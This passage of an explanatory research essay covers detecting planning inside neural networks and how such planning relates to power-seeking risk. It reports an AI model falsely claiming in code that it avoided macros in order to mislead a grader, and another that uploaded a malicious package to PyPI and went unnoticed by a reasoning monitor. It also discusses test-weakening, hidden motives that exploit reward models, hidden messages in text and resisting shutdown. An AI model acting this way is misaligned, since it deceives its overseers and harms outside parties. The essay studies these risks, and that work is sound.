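The main planning results in chess and Sokoban are less exposed to this problem. Jenner and colleagues replaced everything stored on a square, and Bush and colleagues took their vectors from probes trained to predict accurately, regardless of how the agent responded. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that even ordinary patches can create activations that never occur naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) both lie inside it, but taking one entry from each can give (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside. Multiplying a feature by five or seven, as in some of the language-model experiments, carries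 a greater risk. The evidence of planning is therefore stronger when researchers replace a plan that the network formed on its own with activations from another real input, and the behaviour changes.

### Predicting an agent's next five moves

If a network plans, its internal state should help predict what it will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this on four Sokoban agents. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a learned model of the game, MuZero by tree search and Thinker by a procedure it learns. The other two were a DRC agent and IMPALA, an ordinary model-free agent used as the non-planning example.

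For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if it got all five right. Given only the board and the current action, MuZero's predictor was right 40% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87% when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. Accuracy probably couldn't reach 100%, because MuZero searches again before every move and sometimes chooses a different plan. Thinker's plans helped its predictor about as much.

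Activations from DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately. IMPALA probably has no plan, so its gain is a warning against treating better predictions as evidence of one. The activations may just represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

The modest gain for DRC doesn't show that it lacks a plan, either. Bush, Chung and their colleagues later decoded a DRC agent's routes quite accurately, one square at a time. The 2024 predictor had to learn from at most 50,000 examples how the agent stores its plans.

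In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all with this prediction. The blue square has no effect on the reward, so these agents may not represent it. An agent may also not represent a side effect that matters to people but not to its reward, and in that case reading its plan wouldn't reveal the side effect.

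The researchers also tried a behavioural method, simulation, in which they trained a model of the game alongside DRC and IMPALA, let each agent play five steps inside it, and gave the result to the predictor. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the explicit planners' own plans. When the researchers made the game model less accurate, for example by cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, action predictions generally lost more accuracy with simulation than with plan-reading. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent can still follow a plan based on poor predictions, while an agent inside a bad simulation sees strange boards and behaves unusually. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

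These results come from one game and four training methods, and they suggest that the better method depends on what you want to know. A good simulation may be the best way to predict what an agent will do, and it works whether or not the agent plans. But it can't show how the agent chooses its actions, and it may fail in situations that are hard to simulate.

### Reading plans from current language models

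Researchers looking for a plan inside a current language model have no game board to guide them, but these models write out much of their planning before they act. Anyone can read that text, so internal methods are most useful for finding planning that the text leaves out.

Researchers at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't require them to guess the subject of a plan in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a short description in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$, measured by

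$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers tried the method on the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The replacement did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and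 colleagues had found the rhyme plan, so the choice of layer may partly explain why the results differed.

In another case, the model's behaviour seemed to suggest a plan to deceive, but the descriptions were evidence against one. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as though the calculator had returned it. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the reported answer, not at the tokens before it. A feature circuit showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator and relied more on that result than on the calculator's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

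The descriptions suggested the opposite for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions did, and they presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

The best accuracy test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited known biases in the systems that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when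 it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions clearly helped, but the auditor still missed the motive in most attempts. The layer also mattered here, as descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. They often have the general theme right but include made-up details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. The researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's plans this way. They put more trust in themes that recur over several tokens. The method is also slow to apply at scale. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

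The descriptions may also reveal little that a careful reader couldn't get from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind on tasks about a text's content. A language model that saw only the text did as well or better. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter definition of the advantage, under which reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations contain information missing from the transcript.

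Models trained to keep a secret provide a partial test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that hint at a word such as *moon* but never write it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word couldn't have been copied from the text, but a good guesser might work it out from the hints. The right comparison would be a reader who saw only the hints.

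### Mixed evidence from a real incident

Anthropic compared several kinds of evidence in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as evidence that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but in September it decided that this claim had been too strong.

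The researchers examined 234 actions where the written reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. At 44 of these (19%), descriptions of the activations indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no expression of doubt. Another tool measures how much an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Using it, the researchers found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

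Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The model had just read output from real websites, so its activations might represent a payment page as real without the model having any belief about the exercise as a whole. The descriptions could also be wrong.

Behavioural experiments gave a clearer result. The researchers edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, then had the model continue from there many times. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

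What the model wrote about its surroundings had little influence on what it did, unless the evidence was unmistakable. The experiment showed this without reading any activations. However, it can't show what did drive the model's actions, and another model made up the responses from the outside world.

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But written reasoning can mislead. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads this reasoning, it missed this incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Written reasoning may also be getting harder to follow. The Mythos 5 system card describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models and more difficult to interpret.

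### What a convincing test would combine

Suppose researchers suspect that a coding agent sometimes plans, while still reading a task, to weaken the tests instead of fixing the program. They could stop the agent at several hundred points in different tasks, restart it many times from each point, and count how often it weakens the tests. This would measure the tendency that the suspected plan is supposed to explain.

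They would then use a method fixed in advance to try to predict these rates from the activations at each stopping point. A capable model that sees only the transcript would try to predict the same rates. If it did equally well, reading the activations would have added nothing.

If the activations did better, the next step would be to replace the supposed plan with activations from a similar task in which the agent fixes the program. The agent should then leave the tests alone and skip preparatory steps such as opening the test files. Copying the whole activation at the same place would show whether the effect is suspiciously large.

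A habit of weakening tests could still produce all of these results. To check whether the agent evaluates its plan, the researchers could tell it that any change to the tests will be undone. An agent that works out the consequences of its plan should drop the preparatory steps immediately, even in kinds of tasks where it has never had such a warning. Its activations should show a new plan replacing the old one before it acts.

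The researchers would also need to know how often their method misses a plan. They could train copies of the agent to follow various hidden plans, then have another team that doesn't know the plans look for them. If that team found only 15% of them, as in Anthropic's audit, finding nothing in the original agent would be very weak evidence that it has no plan.

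## Does internal look-ahead imply goals or a tendency to seek power?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often single out planning as a concern. Jenner told Filan that this was part of the original motive for studying Leela, because people in the field had long described models that can search or plan internally as scary. A system that works out the consequences of its actions may also work out that money, computing power or freedom from human control would help with almost any objective.

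### From planning to power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out this argument premise by premise. Two of its conditions concern what happens inside a system:

- **Agentic planning:** the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** this model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

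Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. The system does harm without trying to gain power. A power-seeking system might hack into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist when engineers try to disconnect it. To do either as a means of supplying the town, it has to plan with a model of the world that includes the computers it could take over or the engineers who could stop it.

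The argument also needs the system to have an objective that its designers didn't intend. Power then tends to help the system achieve that objective, because power is roughly whatever is useful for many different objectives. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options a system has. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on keeps nine others within reach. If each of the ten is equally likely to rank highest on the system's objective, there is a 90% chance that staying on is the better choice. But training doesn't pick objectives at random, so the chance for real systems could be much higher or lower.

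A system might also gain power without planning to. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, although they earned rewards only for hiding or seeking. Trial and error could have produced this behavior without any agent working out why the blocks were useful, and a search for plans inside the network would then find none. Carlsmith still thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning. A planner could discover a route to power that never came up in training.

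### An ability, a lasting goal and a long horizon

Carlsmith's requirement for agentic planning is fairly modest. The objective need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and the system may have it only while working on a task. AlphaGo and MuZero both qualify, although AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its world model covers only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because the model may not be using the plan to choose its own actions.

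A network can plan without a goal that outlasts the task. The Sokoban agent plans routes for its boxes, and those plans end with the level. A lasting goal would show up across tasks, for example if a coding agent hid a copy of itself in every project it worked on.

How far ahead a system plans is separate from whether it has a lasting goal. An agent with a lasting goal has little reason to acquire a server if that takes a week and the agent never plans more than a minute ahead. A program that schedules ships for the coming year plans much further ahead but may have no goal beyond the schedule. Power-seeking is most plausible in a system that has a lasting goal and plans far enough ahead in the real world for power to help it reach that goal.

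The experiments on chess, Sokoban and rhyme mainly provide evidence about the ability to plan. They found look-ahead of about seven moves in Leela, about 50 in the Sokoban agent and one line of verse in Claude. None tested whether a goal persists from one task to another.

### Is any of these networks an optimiser?

Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if its workings are close enough to planning to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a stricter test that depends only on internal structure. An optimiser, by their definition, searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function, and it must represent that function explicitly. In symbols, it computes

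$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} U(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of options and $U$ is the objective function. Both the search and $U$ have to be inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. The network's objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach a door or to reach something red. Its planned route in those mazes wouldn't show which, because both objectives lead to the same place. Researchers would have to put the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, and see where the planned route goes.

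Applied to the networks in the earlier experiments, the definition gives these results:

| Network | Does it compare alternatives? | Does it represent an objective explicitly? |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | It represents two lines in some positions | Nobody has found one |
| Sokoban agent | It selects between routes for a box | Nobody has found one, though the strength of an arrow works as a crude score |
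| Small transformer trained on trees | No, because only one path leads back from the goal | It stores the goal node, which it copies from the input |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | It had two candidate rhymes, but there is no sign that it compared whole lines | It represents the planned word, but no known score for judging it |

None of these networks clearly meets the definition. The Sokoban agent comes closest to searching, but its crude score doesn't match the training reward, since the score sometimes favours a longer route even though training penalised every step. The tree transformer has the nearest thing to a replaceable goal, because when given a different goal node it works backwards from that node, but it has no alternatives to rank.

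A network that fails the test isn't necessarily safe. Hubinger and colleagues care about optimisers because they expect such systems to push the world consistently in one direction, and they assume that internal search is enough to cause this. But in a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Retargeting the search

If a powerful AI system contained an optimiser of this kind, that structure might make the system easier to control. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes to "just retarget the search". The proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept of something suitable to aim at, such as what its user intends, and a general-purpose search process that could work towards any target. Researchers would locate both and make that concept the search's target.

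This would remove the problem of a learned objective differing from the intended one, because people would set the objective directly, but they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Several commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that trained networks would contain such a search. One argued that a system can't pick the best of 10¹⁰⁰ plans with only 10¹⁵ operations, so most of its skill must lie in the heuristics that suggest a few plans worth considering, and those heuristics may suit only one goal. Another pointed out that the chess engine Stockfish has many specialised ways to judge whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible could keep the search routine, but the heuristics that make it fast would be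 useless.

The reply in the discussion was that some heuristics work for many goals. In a maze, for example, a program can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. People also often take on new tasks without relearning how to think for each one.

Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a retargetable search, although his team didn't look for one. In his post about the project, he points out that Leela could compare lines of play without representing winning as an objective, because its search would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. The steering experiments by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek fit this view. They shifted Leela towards riskier moves by opposing its preference for reducing threats, and that preference looks more like one of many partial criteria for choosing moves than a single goal.

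Jenner thinks the result is "only mildly useful for AI safety", though his co-authors may disagree. The usual safety reasons to study learned search apply to search with a compact objective, which he hadn't expected to find. He also sees no specific safety use for a vague, high-level understanding of a network's algorithm. He told Filan that chess gives unusually clean results and that planning in a language model might look quite different.

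### Did anyone ask for this planning?

The findings may still matter as evidence of what training can produce by itself. One of the two dangers that Hubinger and colleagues describe is unintended optimisation, in which a system ends up with a powerful search procedure that its programmers never meant it to have. They offer a simple model of when this pays off. Suppose training can apply $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$ bits, and training divides the remainder among the situations. Each situation then receives

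$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose it takes $f(x) = 100x$ bits of tuning to produce $x$ bits of learned search. With 10 kinds of situation, each bit of learned search uses up 10 bits of tuning per situation and adds only one. With 1,000 kinds, it uses up only a tenth of a bit, so learned search is well worth having. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model is crude, but it suggests that varied environments favour networks that work out their actions on the spot. They also expected memory that persists between steps to favour such networks. The Sokoban agent had this kind of memory and trained on a huge variety of levels.

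Their guess about chess has held up less well. They thought a network trained to play well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela plays well without built-in search, but researchers have so far found look-ahead along one or two lines and have not found a tree search.

Training encouraged planning to different degrees in these systems. Agents that don't think ahead do badly at Sokoban, so training strongly encouraged planning even though the reward didn't explicitly require it. Leela was trained to imitate the results of a search. Training encouraged planning least in language models, which learned mainly to continue text, and the planning found in them is also the most limited. The evidence therefore supports the claim that training can produce planning when a task strongly rewards it, but gives less support to the idea that planning will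 appear in systems whose tasks hardly need it.

Carlsmith thinks planning may arise as a by-product of training but gives more weight to its usefulness. If people want AI systems to carry out long projects, they will deliberately build systems that plan, whether or not networks learn to plan on their own.

### Plans that never reach the text

Hanna and Ameisen worry about a more specific danger, scheming that never shows in a model's text. Such a model would have to avoid writing about its goal while choosing harmless-looking steps towards that goal.

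Choosing *an* because *accountant* comes next is a very small example of preparing for something not yet written. Larger models were better at this in the experiments, but the ability to represent a later word developed faster than the ability to prepare for it, and a model would need to prepare in order to scheme. The circuit tracing covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the results can't show how well the largest models prepare for later words.

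A transformer's architecture limits how far it can plan without writing out its steps. At each token, the model can use what it computed at earlier tokens, but it can't feed the top layer's result back into the bottom layer. It therefore has to fit any unbroken chain of unwritten steps into its layers, whereas the DRC agent can keep refining a hidden plan for as long as it plays. In the star-graph experiments by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, the best result for a language model was seven steps.

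Seven steps may be enough for some kinds of deception. If Anthropic's descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's activations were accurate, the model had an unwritten reason for the false line in its program, and that reason didn't require a long plan. A model could also hide information in ordinary-looking text and read it back later, which would get around the depth limit. The findings on rhymes and articles don't address that possibility.

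### A weak forward pass in a capable agent

Language models may still be able to plan well despite these limits, because they can write down a partial plan, read it and continue, and they can correct it when a program fails to run.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are rapidly improving in the abilities that AI research requires, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A model's difficulty looking eight steps ahead in a single pass doesn't reliably indicate what it can do as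 an agent.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 10 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

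METR's time-horizon tasks also differ from most real work because they are designed to be self-contained and well specified, whereas people usually draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of a project. Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

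A model with a long time horizon doesn't necessarily plan equally far ahead, since an agent could finish a long programming job by fixing whichever test fails next. Still, an agent that chooses tools, divides up a project and changes course after a setback probably meets Carlsmith's standard for agentic planning, regardless of what its individual forward passes compute.

### Power beyond the board

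Look-ahead in a board game is not a sign that a network is disposed to gain power. Even if researchers found a full tree search in Leela, with an explicit objective of winning, Leela would still lack strategic awareness. Its inputs describe pieces on squares and its outputs are moves. It has no way to represent having more computing power or trying to stop people from turning it off, which are two of the scenarios in Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness.

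Something like the argument about power holds within chess. Extra pieces help with almost any plan, so a good player usually tries to win them, but gives them up when a sacrifice leads to mate. This illustrates how a planner can value resources as a means to an end. But nothing in the network connects advantages in chess to power over people.

Language models have the opposite profile. They were trained on a lot of text about money, computers and governments, so they can probably answer Carlsmith's questions, but that knowledge matters only if they use it when they make plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs strategic awareness with situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, because a model might correctly suspect that it is being tested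 without having any plan that involves gaining power.

### Which premises do the findings affect?

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and its conclusion is only as probable as all six being true together. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. The findings on look-ahead mainly concern part of one premise, that people will be able to build capable systems that plan.

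The look-ahead findings change little for someone who already accepts that advanced systems will plan. If that person raises the probability from 95% to 98% and leaves everything else alone, the overall risk estimate rises by about 3% of its previous value. The findings could matter much more to someone who thinks that trained networks only store heuristics, since going from 20% to 60% would triple the estimate. METR's results are a more direct reason for that person to change their mind, though, because they concern the kind of system that might have access to money and computers.

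The Sokoban agent learned to plan without being programmed to, so people who find the argument strong can also use it to test methods for reading and changing plans, including methods they hope to use on more dangerous systems.

Skeptics of the argument can point out that nobody has found a general-purpose search with a hidden objective in any of these networks. This counts against accounts of AI risk that depend mainly on such a search. Wentworth allows that systems without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. But Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't require an explicit objective, and Leela is a reason to take that version seriously, because it plays chess better than almost everyone alive, apparently without a compact goal inside it. A system may therefore not need such a goal to be very good at bringing about particular outcomes.
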